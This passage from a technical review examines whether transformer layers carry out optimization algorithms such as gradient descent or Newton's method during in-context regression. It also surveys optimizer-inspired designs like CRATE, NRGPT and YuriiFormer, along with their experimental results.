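The comparison with conjugate gradient is stronger evidence that the transformer does not use a first-order method. At each step, conjugate gradient reaches the lowest in-context loss that any combination of the gradients so far can give, so no choice of learning rates or momentum could reach a lower loss in the same number of steps. The transformer still improved faster, matching about 7 conjugate gradient steps at layer 6 and about 14 at layer 7. BFGS, which uses curvature, improved at about the same rate as the transformer, as did Newton's method.

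On the badly conditioned prompts, with variances of 100 and 1, the final layers matched about 21 Newton iterations, as they did on the original prompts. The similarity of errors was 0.99, but the similarity of induced weights was 0.94, down from 0.97 on the original prompts. Gradient descent after 3,000 steps scored about the same on both measures. Queries vary ten times as much in the steep directions, so the weights in the flat directions have little effect on predictions, and the network may not have fully solved for them.

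The pattern held with a little noise, with a single head per layer, and with 24 layers. When small neural networks generated the targets, predictions still improved much faster with depth than gradient descent's did, but the similarities were lower. With one type of activation function, the first five layers produced no comparable progress.

### First-order or second-order

Fu and colleagues presented their results as evidence against the gradient descent hypothesis. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024), Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues replied by proving that GD++, with suitable $\gamma$ and learning rates, converges to the least-squares solution at the same rate as Iterative Newton. They offered this as a plausible explanation of the Newton-like behaviour. Fu and colleagues answered in a footnote that such a variant approximates the inverse implicitly, and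 that the theorem therefore supports their own claim.

Both sides can say this because "second-order" can describe either what an algorithm computes or how fast it converges. GD++ never forms and inverts a curvature matrix. But with $\gamma$ chosen as above, its transformation of the inputs is, up to a change of scale, the standard Newton iteration for $S^{-1/2}$, the inverse square root of $S$. Multiplying the inputs by $S^{-1/2}$ makes the curvature equal in every direction, so one gradient step is then enough. The experiments rule out one plain gradient step per layer in the deeper networks, but they don't show whether those networks correct the inputs, as GD++ does, or refine an inverse and apply it at the end.

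The speed that Fu and colleagues measured does not settle the question. In the example with eigenvalues 100 and 1, eight layers of GD++ leave about as much error as 15 or 16 Newton iterations, or about two iterations per layer. The GD++ schedule in that example was chosen for simplicity, and trained layers with softmax and feed-forward parts could well be faster, so three iterations per layer may be possible.

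Vector length is slight evidence for GD++ over Newton's method. Fu and colleagues found that one-head networks with vectors of length 32 could solve the 20-dimensional problem. Their Newton construction needs 40 entries because it keeps both $x_t$ and $Mx_t$ in the same token, while GD++ needs only 21, for one input and one target. However, a more compact version of Newton's method may exist, and neither construction accounts for the causal mask in the trained networks. Under a causal mask, each token would have to use a different $S$, computed from the examples before it.

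Researchers could distinguish between the two accounts by adding $v^\top x_j$ to the stored target of every example partway through the network. In the Newton construction, the targets stay unchanged until the final layers, so the prediction should shift by the full $v^\top x_{\text{query}}$ wherever the edit occurs. In GD++, the prediction should shift only by the part that the remaining layers can still fit, so later edits should have less effect. Researchers would first have to find where the network stores its targets.

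Vladymyrov and colleagues also trained linear transformers on a harder task, where the noise level varied between prompts. GD++ did poorly, much like ridge regression with one fixed noise level. Unrestricted linear transformers did better, and so did networks with diagonal weight matrices, in which four numbers describe each layer. One of the four shrinks the targets by an amount that depends on $\sum_i y_i^2$, which provides a rough estimate of the noise. This is useful because ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weights by roughly $n/(n+\sigma^2)$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and the inputs have variance 1. For 20 examples, that factor is 0.95 at a noise variance of 1 and 0.5 at a noise variance of 20.

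None of the textbook algorithms listed earlier as candidates includes this step. Vladymyrov and colleagues still interpret the learned algorithm as preconditioned gradient descent with a momentum-like term. They prove that every layer of a linear transformer maintains a linear regression model, but the proof holds for any weights, including random ones. So the evidence for which algorithm the model learned comes from the trained values of those four numbers.

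### Closed-form solutions that use layer normalization

Gradient descent and Newton's method both avoid division by multiplying repeatedly. With a single input variable, least squares needs only one division. If $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the means of the examples, $V$ the variance of the inputs and $C$ their covariance with the targets, the prediction for a query $u$ is

$$\hat y = \bar y + \frac{C}{V}(u - \bar x).$$

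Layer normalization divides by a standard deviation, so a network can use it to divide by $V$ if that standard deviation is proportional to $V$. Suppose attention produces the vector $(V, \epsilon, -\epsilon, -V)$, where $\epsilon$ is very small. Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is about $V/\sqrt2$, so normalization turns $\epsilon$ into about $\sqrt2\,\epsilon/V$. If $\epsilon$ is proportional to $C(u - \bar x)$, the result is the second term of the prediction, up to a known factor. Akyürek and colleagues had used layer normalization for division in their constructions.

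*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, July 2026) built a two-layer linear attention network on this principle. The first layer subtracts the means and the second divides by $V$. Hagiwara then trained networks of the same size, with vectors of length 4, on prompts of 50 noisy examples. If the trained networks had learned the same method, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in the last normalization should correlate with $1/V$ across prompts. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in two of ten runs. It was only 0.51 in the most accurate run, so that network probably used another method.

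One of the two runs with a high correlation gave more direct evidence. When Hagiwara set all the output weights to zero except the one that reads a single entry of the query token, the network's output still nearly matched the least-squares line. The other entries made small corrections that the construction does not explain.

In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), Hagiwara added a mask that excludes the query from the means and variances. Again two of ten runs had correlations above 0.9, and this time one of them was also the most accurate of the ten. Its output followed the formula almost exactly, with coefficients of 1.000, 1.000 and −1.003 on $\bar y$, $uC/V$ and $\bar xC/V$, compared with 1, 1 and −1 in the formula. Internally, the query token and the example tokens each contributed terms absent from the formula, such as $\bar y/V$, but these cancelled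 in the sum.

These two runs are good evidence that training can find division by layer normalization, but the task hardly required it. With 50 standard Gaussian inputs, $V$ is usually within about 0.2 of 1, so a few multiplications approximate $1/V$ well. Four gradient steps with a well-chosen learning rate had a mean squared error of 0.00006, the same as the best network. Hagiwara suggests that two layers are too few for four steps, but this assumes one step per layer, and layers that also transform their inputs can achieve more. Prompts with widely varying input variances would be a better test. The training was also unusual because the networks learned from the least-squares predictions themselves, with a penalty that pushed some of their weights towards zero.

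### Which kinds of evidence each experiment provides

Only the smallest networks have weights that match a known algorithm. For the larger ones, the evidence comes from outputs, readouts and probes. None of these experiments overwrites an intermediate estimate to see whether later layers respond as the algorithm would.

| Experiment | Outputs | Internal states | Weights | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
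| von Oswald and colleagues, one layer | Match one gradient step | Follow from the weights | Match after rescaling | Repeating the layer acts like repeating the step |
| von Oswald and colleagues, two looped passes | Match GD++ | Follow from the weights | Match after rescaling | None |
| von Oswald and colleagues, five layers | Match GD++ with ten fitted numbers | Not compared | Match for some seeds only | None |
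| Akyürek and colleagues | Match least squares or ridge regression | Probes find $X^\top y$, then the weights | Not compared | None |
| Fu and colleagues | Match least squares | Readouts advance about three Newton iterations per layer | Not compared | None |
| Vladymyrov and colleagues, varying noise | Better than GD++ | Follow from the weights | Nearly diagonal, with terms that GD++ lacks | None |
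| Hagiwara, July | Close to least squares | Divisor follows $V$ in two of ten runs | Partial match | One output entry nearly suffices |
| Hagiwara, November | Match least squares | Divisor follows $V$ in two of ten runs | Differ from the construction | None |

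## Trained regression models outside their training conditions

A correct least-squares algorithm works on any problem with a unique solution, and running it longer makes the answer more accurate. The transformers in the regression experiments matched such algorithms mainly on prompts like those in training, and only to a few decimal places. For example, *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* reports a normalized squared error of 0.0006 with 40 examples in 20 dimensions, where least squares makes no error.

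### More layers stop helping

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 64 layers to solve 20 equations in 5 unknowns. At first, extra layers reduced the error faster than extra gradient descent steps would have, which agrees with Fu and colleagues' results. The gains then shrank, and 64 layers did little better than 32. The best networks had a mean squared error near $10^{-8}$, about a million times that of gradient descent run to convergence.

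This plateau rules out exact gradient steps, but an inexact iteration would level off too. Suppose each layer halves the error in the estimate and adds a new error of 0.00005. The total settles at 0.0001, where each layer adds as much error as it removes, and the squared error then stays at $10^{-8}$ however many more layers follow. The plateau is therefore better evidence of how accurately the layers calculate than of whether they iterate.

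Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to multiplication, which every gradient step requires. They trained small transformers on individual operations. Two-layer transformers copied entries between tokens or applied a linear map with an error of about $10^{-8}$, but eight-layer ones only reached $10^{-6}$ when multiplying entries. Larger vectors, more heads and wider feed-forward networks helped little.

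Softmax attention cannot multiply two token entries exactly for all inputs, whatever its weights. It outputs a weighted average of values that are linear functions of the tokens. This average is never larger than the largest value, so it grows at most in proportion to the entries, while the product of two entries grows with the square of their scale. The theorem covers only one head in one layer. Feed-forward networks can approximate products over a limited range, which is enough when the training data also covers a limited range.

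Linear attention and gated convolutions can both multiply exactly. A gated convolution filters the sequence, then multiplies the result entry by entry with another copy of the sequence. With hand-set weights, a 100-layer gated convolution network carried out gradient descent to an error of $10^{-13}$. But exact multiplication is evidently not enough if training can't find the right weights. When Liu and colleagues trained such networks on the whole least-squares problem, the networks did no better than transformers, and the largest did 100 times worse than transformers of the same size.

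Liu and colleagues then set an easier task: outputting the gradient at a given point. The remaining obstacle was random variation between training batches, which outweighs the useful signal once errors are tiny. With an adaptive learning rate and averaged updates, three-layer networks of both kinds reached an error of about $10^{-13}$. Using their outputs as the gradient in an ordinary descent loop gave solutions with an error of about $10^{-12}$. Restoring layer normalization and feed-forward parts to the gated convolution network made its gradients up to a million times less accurate. The method also worked for up to four descent steps at once, but deeper networks became unstable in training.

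Because these networks were trained to predict gradients, they provide evidence about which standard components limit precision, but not about what a transformer learns when it is trained only on final answers.

### Larger targets

When Liu and colleagues scaled only the solutions, and hence the targets, by a factor of ten, a 12-layer transformer's error rose by a factor of $10^8$. They kept the singular values of the input matrix fixed, so the curvature stayed the same and gradient descent with a stored learning rate would still have converged.

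A network that fails outside its training range may still compute gradient steps inside it. Among the networks trained on gradients, the linear attention network did about as badly as the transformer on larger targets, and its repeated steps diverged once the solutions were more than four times their training scale. Yet it computed gradients to about six decimal places on its training distribution. The gated convolution network in this group handled larger targets far better than the transformer did.

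Leftover high-degree terms are a likely cause of errors outside the training range. Three layers of linear attention can produce products of up to 27 input entries. A product of nine target entries could be too small to notice during training, but it would grow a billionfold if the targets grew tenfold. Giannou and colleagues found that a linear attention model with 5 layers did better than models with 7, 10 or 12 layers outside the training range, but not inside it.

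Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, tested softmax transformers on noiseless polynomials of degree 1 to 6. They trained a 12-layer network for each degree, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. At test time they drew coefficients between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$ and kept the same input range. The transformers' errors rose abruptly at every degree as $\sigma$ increased, while least squares stayed exact.

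They also compared the transformer with kernel methods, because some researchers interpret in-context learning as kernel regression. Nadaraya–Watson regression averages the targets, giving more weight to examples whose inputs resemble the query. Kernel ridge regression fits a function built from similarities between inputs. The next table gives mean squared errors for straight lines. Its last row is a calculation explained below.

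| Method | $\sigma=1$ | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 10.4 | 27.1 |
| Nadaraya–Watson | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 1.14 | 2.75 |
| Kernel ridge, Gaussian kernel | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.057 | 0.095 | 0.23 |
| Kernel ridge, polynomial kernel | 0.00002 | 0.00009 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.0011 | 0.0023 |
| Least squares with coefficients capped at 1.45 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 3.98 | 10.9 | 27.8 |

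The kernel errors grow roughly a hundredfold from $\sigma = 1$ to $\sigma = 10$ because these methods are linear in the targets, while the transformer's error grows by a factor of three million. This difference is evidence against the transformer using a kernel method, and equally against it using gradient descent from zero with any stored learning rates, provided the arithmetic is exact. Naim and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying every target in a prompt by the same factor. A linear rule's predictions would have grown by that factor, but the transformer's grew much less.

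The capped rule fits a line by least squares and then limits each coefficient to between -1.45 and 1.45. Its expected error is $4(\sigma-1.45)^3/(9\sigma)$ for $\sigma$ above 1.45. Although the rule has only one fitted number, its error is close to the transformer's at every scale. The transformer's average errors are therefore compatible with accurate least squares inside the training range and saturation just beyond it, though they are not enough to show that it caps coefficients. Saturation does not increase the training error, because no coefficient exceeds 1 in training.

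Naim and colleagues propose two architectural causes. The first is the final layer normalization, which they prove bounds the network's predictions, so the predictions cannot follow a growing polynomial indefinitely. But a network trained without that normalization failed in the same way, with an error of 36 at $\sigma = 10$. The second is that attention concentrates on too few tokens. When they moved the query to nine times its training range, the first layer's heads attended to the equivalent of 1.8 tokens on average.

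The evidence that this concentration causes the failure is weaker. Flattening the attention weights didn't help, and neither did training with linear attention, which gave an error of 30 at $\sigma = 10$. A network with no attention had an error of 42. The one design that stayed accurate used a transformer to compute features from the inputs and a built-in ridge regression to fit the targets. Its error rose from 0.0007 to 0.08, about the hundredfold increase that linearity requires.

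Training on a wider range keeps the network from failing until $\sigma$ is larger, but makes it less precise. A network trained with inputs and coefficients between −10 and 10 had an error of 0.49 at $\sigma = 10$, but its error at $\sigma = 1$ was 0.13, thousands of times the original network's.

Adversarial prompts, like rescaling, can expose a difference between transformers and least squares. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) alters the inputs in a prompt to force a chosen wrong prediction. On prompts designed to mislead transformers, least squares made quite different predictions from the transformers, and the gap widened as the chosen value became more unusual.

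### Few tasks or many

In the experiments above, every prompt has its own weights or coefficients. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew the weights from a fixed set of $M$ vectors. The best predictor for such training data compares the examples with every stored vector $w^{(m)}$ and averages the vectors according to their fit:

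$$\hat w = \sum_{m=1}^M p_m w^{(m)}, \qquad p_m \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \big(y_i - w^{(m)\top}x_i\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is now the noise variance. This memorizing predictor looks up an answer and takes no optimization steps. Suppose the stored weights are 1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and a prompt contains the single example $x = 1$, $y = 3$. The memorizing predictor estimates the weight as 1, and more examples from the line $y = 3x$ would not change that. Ridge regression with the optimal penalty gives 2.4 and approaches 3 as examples accumulate.

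In 8 dimensions, a transformer trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). Further training on the same tasks made the network more like the memorizing predictor below this threshold but more like ridge regression above it, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss. The threshold only roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, and it fell when training penalized large weights.

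Training on enough tasks can produce a rule that works for tasks absent from training. However, the new tasks came from the same Gaussian distribution as the old ones, so this result doesn't show whether the rule works for larger targets. Raventós and colleagues also compared only the network's outputs with those of ridge regression, and did not study how the network computes its answer.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, dispute what happens above the threshold. They model a network's output as a weighted average of the memorizing predictor and a generalizing one, which for regression is ridge regression. After $N$ training steps, the odds of memorizing are given by

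$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorizing})}{P(\text{generalizing})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K_\beta.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's training loss is, and $\Delta K_\beta$ is how much more complex that predictor is, measured by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The generalizing predictor dominates early because it is simpler, but the memorizing predictor's loss advantage accumulates with training. With three fitted numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the model explained 97% of the variation in the regression networks' predictions on average.

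According to this account, networks trained on many tasks also drift towards memorizing, but very slowly. The time until the memorizing predictor takes over grows faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this prediction mainly on a simpler problem, estimating the proportions of coloured balls in an urn. Raventós and colleagues had quadrupled the training time of a small regression network and saw no change in its threshold, but they could have missed a slow enough drift.

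Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for both patterns. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one, and found two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the networks memorized the chains. Between the two, they first learned to generalize and later switched to memorizing. Above the upper threshold, generalization appeared to last indefinitely, probably because the network could no longer store the chains reliably.

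Gibson and colleagues also cut connections one at a time and showed that the two behaviours use different circuits. The generalizing circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. The memorizing circuit compresses the sequence into a vector that identifies the chain, then retrieves the stored probabilities. Neither circuit refines an estimate over repeated steps. Regression may work differently, but this result is a reason not to assume that a change in a model's outputs comes from the same algorithm with new settings.

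*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) shows mathematically that a single layer of linear attention can also pass from memorizing to generalizing. The transition comes when the number of tasks is about equal to the input dimension. Letey and colleagues found that it comes at the same point when the training tasks are unevenly distributed, whatever the test tasks are. In 8 dimensions that means about eight tasks, compared with the thousands that Raventós and colleagues needed. Larger networks probably need more tasks because they have more room to memorize.

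### Separating a tuned iteration from other methods

These failures count against an exact, general algorithm, but they do not rule out an iteration tuned to the training data. Gradient descent with a fixed step also diverges when the inputs grow enough, and an iteration with a stored preconditioner can fail even if the inputs stay the same size. Naim and colleagues trained a network on straight lines with inputs between 0 and 1, then tested it between −1 and 0, where its error rose sharply. Plain gradient descent on the slope and intercept would do equally well on both intervals, because the curvatures are the same. But if the iteration used the inverse curvature matrix for the first interval as its stored preconditioner, each step on the second interval would multiply one component of the error by about −13.

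This defence does not explain failures on larger targets, because larger targets do not change the curvature. To account for those failures with a tuned iteration, we would also have to assume that the model's arithmetic is approximate and becomes inaccurate outside the training range. That is plausible for softmax attention and feed-forward networks, but the extra assumption makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since almost any failure on unusually large numbers would fit it.

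A better experiment would keep the individual numbers in the prompt within their usual range and change only the curvature. With 20 Gaussian examples in 5 dimensions, for example, the largest curvature averages about 1.8 and a learning rate of 0.8 works well. Researchers could build prompts whose inputs have ordinary lengths but nearly all point along one line, with a different line for each prompt. The curvature along that line would be close to 5, so each step would multiply the error there by $1 - 0.8 \times 5 = -3$.

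A network running this iteration should overshoot the answer, with an error that changes sign and grows from layer to layer. Researchers could fit the learning rates to each layer's predictions on ordinary prompts, then predict the failures on the aligned prompts without further fitting. For deeper networks, they would instead fit the stored constants of GD++ or Iterative Newton, which can also diverge when the curvature is too large. If the network failed as predicted at each layer, that would be strong evidence that it runs a tuned iteration. If it stayed accurate or failed in some other pattern, the fitted iteration would not describe the network, and faulty arithmetic on large inputs or targets could not explain the mismatch.

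## Transformers designed as optimizers

A designer can choose an objective first and then build transformer layers that lower it, whereas the layers of an ordinary transformer need not lower any particular objective. If the restrictions needed to guarantee this do not reduce accuracy, ordinary transformers could already be satisfying something like them. Because the objective is known, anyone can also check whether the layers still lower it after training.

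### CRATE and its compression objective

*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) introduced CRATE, the coding rate transformer. Its layers should move the token vectors into a few low-dimensional subspaces and leave most of their entries at zero. With the tokens as the columns of $Z$, the quantity to minimize is

$$\lambda\|Z\|_0 + R^c(Z; U) - R(Z).$$

The first term counts nonzero entries. $R$ is the coding rate, roughly the number of bits it takes to store the tokens to a fixed precision, and it grows as the tokens spread out. $R^c$ is the same measure applied within each subspace. Up to constants,

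$$R(Z) = \tfrac12\log\det(I + \beta Z^\top Z), \qquad R^c(Z; U) = \sum_k R(U_k^\top Z),$$

where the columns of $U_k$ span subspace $k$.

Suppose two tokens both equal $(0.71, 0.71)$, the subspaces are the two coordinate axes, $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The objective is $0.4 + 0.69 - 0.55 = 0.54$. If instead each axis has one token of length 1, the objective falls to $0.2 + 0.69 - 0.69 = 0.2$.

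Each layer takes two steps. The first is an approximate gradient step on $R^c$. For subspace $k$ the exact gradient is

$$\beta\, U_kU_k^\top Z\,\big(I + \beta Z^\top U_kU_k^\top Z\big)^{-1}.$$

CRATE approximates the inverse with the first two terms of its series expansion, $I - \beta Z^\top U_kU_k^\top Z$. The entries of $Z^\top U_kU_k^\top Z$ are the inner products of every pair of projected tokens. CRATE treats these as attention scores and applies a softmax to them. In the resulting attention head, one matrix supplies the queries, keys and values, as *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (2024) points out.

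The second step replaces the feed-forward network with one ISTA iteration, which rewrites each token as a sparse combination of the columns of a learned dictionary. This step doesn't raise $R$ directly, but the argument is that a nearly orthogonal dictionary leaves $R$ about the same.

The series expansion is accurate only for small tokens. For a single one-dimensional token $z$ with $\beta = 1$, the exact gradient is $z/(1+z^2)$, so a small enough step always shrinks the token. The truncated version, $z(1-z^2)$, changes sign at $z = 1$. At $z = 2$ the exact gradient is 0.4 and the truncated one is $-6$, which would make the token grow. The softmax alters the step again, so the derivation doesn't guarantee descent even before training.

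Training then fits the subspaces and dictionaries to the task separately for each layer. The objective depends on the subspaces, so it also differs between layers.

*An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (2024) measured the objective at each layer of CRATE and several variants during training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With random weights, the objective fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and then rose. Training made it higher. The paper suggests that the untrained network compresses too much and loses useful information, and that training counteracts this. If so, the descent comes from the architecture, and training works partly against it. Yang and colleagues' restricted transformers had also lowered their energy with random weights.

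A longer paper with the same main title, *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), claims that CRATE's layers keep their designed role across several tasks and kinds of data. The later measurements are compatible with this claim, because the objective can fall from one layer to the next through much of a trained network and still be higher than it was before training. But *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* says that in trained networks of this type, including CRATE, the objective does not fall steadily from layer to layer, and that nothing makes the learned weights satisfy the conditions for descent.

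### What an energy costs at equal size

Energy Transformer and NRGPT tie their weights so that one repeated block follows the gradient of an energy function. Their designers compared them with ordinary transformers of about the same size.

Hoover and colleagues trained Energy Transformer to fill in ImageNet photographs with about half of their 196 patches hidden, using 12 steps of descent. They found that a step size of 1, which ordinary transformers use implicitly, made the descent noticeably less smooth, and settled on 0.1. In the early steps, attention contributed most by bringing in information from visible patches, and the memory part sharpened the picture later. Dehmamy and colleagues trained NRGPT on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and compared it with a standard GPT and with a recurrent GPT, which repeats one ordinary block.

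| Task and measure | Energy model | Ordinary transformer | Ordinary block, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden image patches, signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (higher is better) | 21.51 (4.28M parameters) | 22.11 (5.52M) | – |
| OpenWebText, validation loss (lower is better) | 3.30 (128M) | 2.93 (124M) | 3.08 (126M) |
| MMLU exam questions, accuracy | 29.3% (128M) | 28.0% (124M) | 26.0% (126M) |

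The image result is close. A gap of 0.6 decibels corresponds to about 15% more squared error, and Energy Transformer had 22% fewer parameters.

The language result is less favourable. Repeating one block instead of using separate layers raises the loss by 0.15, and replacing that block with the gradient of an energy raises it by another 0.22. If ordinary blocks came close to satisfying NRGPT's restrictions, imposing them should have raised the loss only slightly, so the second increase is some evidence that they don't. However, NRGPT was also more sensitive to its training settings, and better tuning might narrow the gap. NRGPT's advantage on MMLU means little because random guessing scores 25%, and Dehmamy and colleagues advise caution about it.

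The restrictions hurt performance less on easier tasks. On nested arithmetic, such as finding the maximum or median of short lists, the recurrent GPT reached 80% accuracy with about 23,000 parameters, while the two versions of NRGPT needed 24,000 and 30,000. On Shakespeare's plays, NRGPT's best validation losses were similar to those of ordinary models, and it overfitted less. However, NRGPT needs up to twice as much computation per step as a recurrent GPT with the same number of parameters.

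Energy Transformer's strongest results were on graphs. In one task, finding fraudulent reviews or accounts in networks of users and transactions, it scored higher than a graph transformer on all four datasets, whether 1% or 40% of the labels were available for training. But in six of these eight settings the best version applied its block only once, so it could have benefited from a well-designed update but not from repeated descent. The exception was T-Social, the largest dataset, where the model took three steps and led the graph transformer by about 15 points on the main accuracy measure. On separate graph classification tasks, Hoover and colleagues stacked four blocks with different weights and applied each once, so the network as a whole doesn't descend a single energy.

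### Descent outside the stack

Energy-Based Transformers, which Gladstone and colleagues introduced in 2025, have a similar name but put the optimization somewhere else. An ordinary stack of layers reads the context together with a candidate for the next token and outputs one number, the energy $E(x, \hat y)$, which should be low when the candidate $\hat y$ fits the context $x$. The model then improves the candidate by gradient descent:

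$$\hat y \leftarrow \hat y - \alpha\,\frac{\partial E(x, \hat y)}{\partial \hat y}.$$

Each optimization step in an Energy-Based Transformer requires a forward pass through the whole network to compute the energy and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The layers evaluate the energy, and the iterations happen outside them. In NRGPT, by contrast, each application of the block is a gradient step. The success of an Energy-Based Transformer would therefore show that descent on a learned energy is useful, but not whether successive layers are iterations.

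An explicit energy can also indicate when to stop iterating, so that a model can run more steps for harder predictions. Dehmamy and colleagues consider this a major attraction of energy models. The signal is unreliable in NRGPT, however, because a token's energy can rise while the representations of earlier tokens are still changing.

### Adding momentum between layers

YuriiFormer (January 2026) keeps the ordinary attention and feed-forward parts but changes how their outputs enter the residual stream. Zimin and colleagues view a standard transformer as alternating between plain gradient steps on an interaction energy and on a per-token energy, so an obvious improvement is to use a faster optimizer.

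They chose Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which carries a velocity $V$ from step to step. The attention half of a layer becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
V &\leftarrow \beta V + \gamma\,\mathrm{Attn}(X + \mu V),\\
X &\leftarrow X + V,
\end{aligned}$$

and the feed-forward half has the same form. The network evaluates attention at $X + \mu V$, a point slightly ahead in the direction of travel. Training sets $\mu$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for each half-layer, and the velocity is normalized after every update.

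On OpenWebText, a 12-layer YuriiFormer had a validation loss of 2.920, against 2.990 for the standard design. With 24 layers the losses were 2.702 and 2.758. When given ten examples first, the 12-layer YuriiFormer scored 31.8% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, against 30.0% for the standard design. Removing the lookahead by setting $\mu = 0$, which gives the older heavy-ball method, kept most of the gain, with a loss of 2.925. Alternating the two parts also worked better than applying them at the same time, with or without momentum.

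In May 2026, *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* extended the comparison to other optimizers. The best design, TMMFormer, follows the triple momentum method and also learns how much of the velocity to add to $X$. Its loss on OpenWebText was 2.934, compared with 2.941 for YuriiFormer and 3.008 for a standard transformer in the same experiments. Other designs use preconditioning taken from optimizers for training neural networks. One, based on Adam, divides each entry of the update by a running estimate of its typical size. Another, based on Muon, reshapes the update into a matrix and makes its singular values roughly equal.

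Several of these designs combine momentum with preconditioning, so the study also tested each ingredient alone:

| Loss on OpenWebText | No preconditioning | Adam-style | Muon-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without momentum | 3.008 | 3.015 | 3.033 |
| With momentum | 2.945 | 2.991 | 3.010 |

Momentum helps in every column, and preconditioning hurts in both rows. Plain heavy-ball momentum provides about 85% of TMMFormer's improvement over the standard transformer.

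The momentum models also have more parameters, about 163 million against 124 million, because separate embedding tables supply each token's starting velocity. Zimin and colleagues leave these tables out when they call their models equal in size. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, widening the standard transformer to 163 million parameters closed about 40% of its gap to TMMFormer. The Adam- and Muon-style designs with momentum are as large as TMMFormer but gained much less, so parameter count can't be the whole explanation. TMMFormer's advantage also depends on the training optimizer, since it shrank from 0.074 to about 0.04 when AdamW alone trained all the weights.

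### From a useful design to a claim about ordinary transformers

The argument for treating these results as evidence about ordinary transformers is that the optimization view predicted them. If layers take gradient steps on a badly conditioned energy, momentum should help a great deal. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* proves that, in a simplified local model with condition number $\kappa$, momentum improves the best error factor per step from $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ to $(\sqrt\kappa-1)/(\sqrt\kappa+1)$. For $\kappa = 100$, twelve steps at these rates leave 79% of the error without momentum and 9% with it.

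But the same theory predicts that good preconditioning should help too. The study's explanation is that the Adam-style rescaling is nearly the same for every entry, and the normalization that follows removes any common factor. The learned matrices inside attention and the feed-forward network may also precondition the step already. These explanations are plausible, but they would let the optimization view fit either result, so the success of momentum is weaker evidence for that view.

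Momentum also has an effect that does not depend on the layers minimizing an energy function. Ignoring normalization, a velocity with $\beta = 0.5$ adds each part's output to the residual stream once in full, then again at half strength, then at a quarter, and so on. Later layers receive recent outputs through a second channel, in different proportions from the main sum. That could help a network whose layers compute unrelated things. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the second stream freely learned mixing weights and checking whether the learned weights resemble momentum.

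The experiments compare how well the models predict text but don't track an energy from layer to layer. Zimin and colleagues call optimization algorithms "design analogies rather than literal solvers" and don't expect the algorithms' guarantees to carry over to transformers.

### Forcing the loss to fall at every layer

*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, from January 2026, leaves the architecture alone and changes the training. A shared readout turns each layer's output into a prediction, and the average loss $\mathbb{E}f_l$ of that prediction has to fall by a set fraction:

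$$\mathbb{E}f_l \le (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}f_{l-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, 24 layers would have to reduce the loss to 8% of its starting value. Training attaches a penalty to each constraint and raises it while a layer violates that constraint. The loss being reduced is the prediction error, as in the older work on image networks.

The constraints clearly changed how the loss fell across the layers of RoBERTa, a 24-layer language model adapted to judge whether film reviews were positive. After ordinary training, the loss stayed high until the last few layers and spiked at the 19th. With the constraints, it fell smoothly. Some of this difference may come from the readout, which ordinary training fits only to the final layer. A high loss in the middle layers could mean that the readout can't use the information there.

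The constrained networks were often more robust. Constrained RoBERTa lost accuracy more slowly when random noise in the token embeddings exceeded the training level, and it also did better on text with altered characters and missing words. Stricter constraints made the networks more robust and reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% under familiar conditions. The benefit was smaller on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It was absent for Yang and colleagues' restricted transformer, the only architecture in the text experiments that was derived from an energy. In video denoising, constrained models did better under heavy noise in five of nine combinations of architecture and dataset, about the same in three and slightly worse in one.

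In the largest test, Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned to follow instructions. GPT-5, used as the judge, preferred the constrained and ordinary versions equally often when the inputs were clean, but preferred the constrained version 70% of the time when the noise was strong.

A theorem partly supports these results. It shows that as the number of layers grows, the best average loss reached by any layer approaches the optimum, up to an error that increases as the test data differ more from the training data. The theorem concerns averages, so the loss on an individual text can still rise between layers. The experiments compare constrained networks with networks trained only on their final output, so some of the robustness may come from training the middle layers to make predictions rather than from the descent constraint. Training a network on every layer's loss without that constraint could test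 this.

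## Optimization along the sequence and optimization across layers

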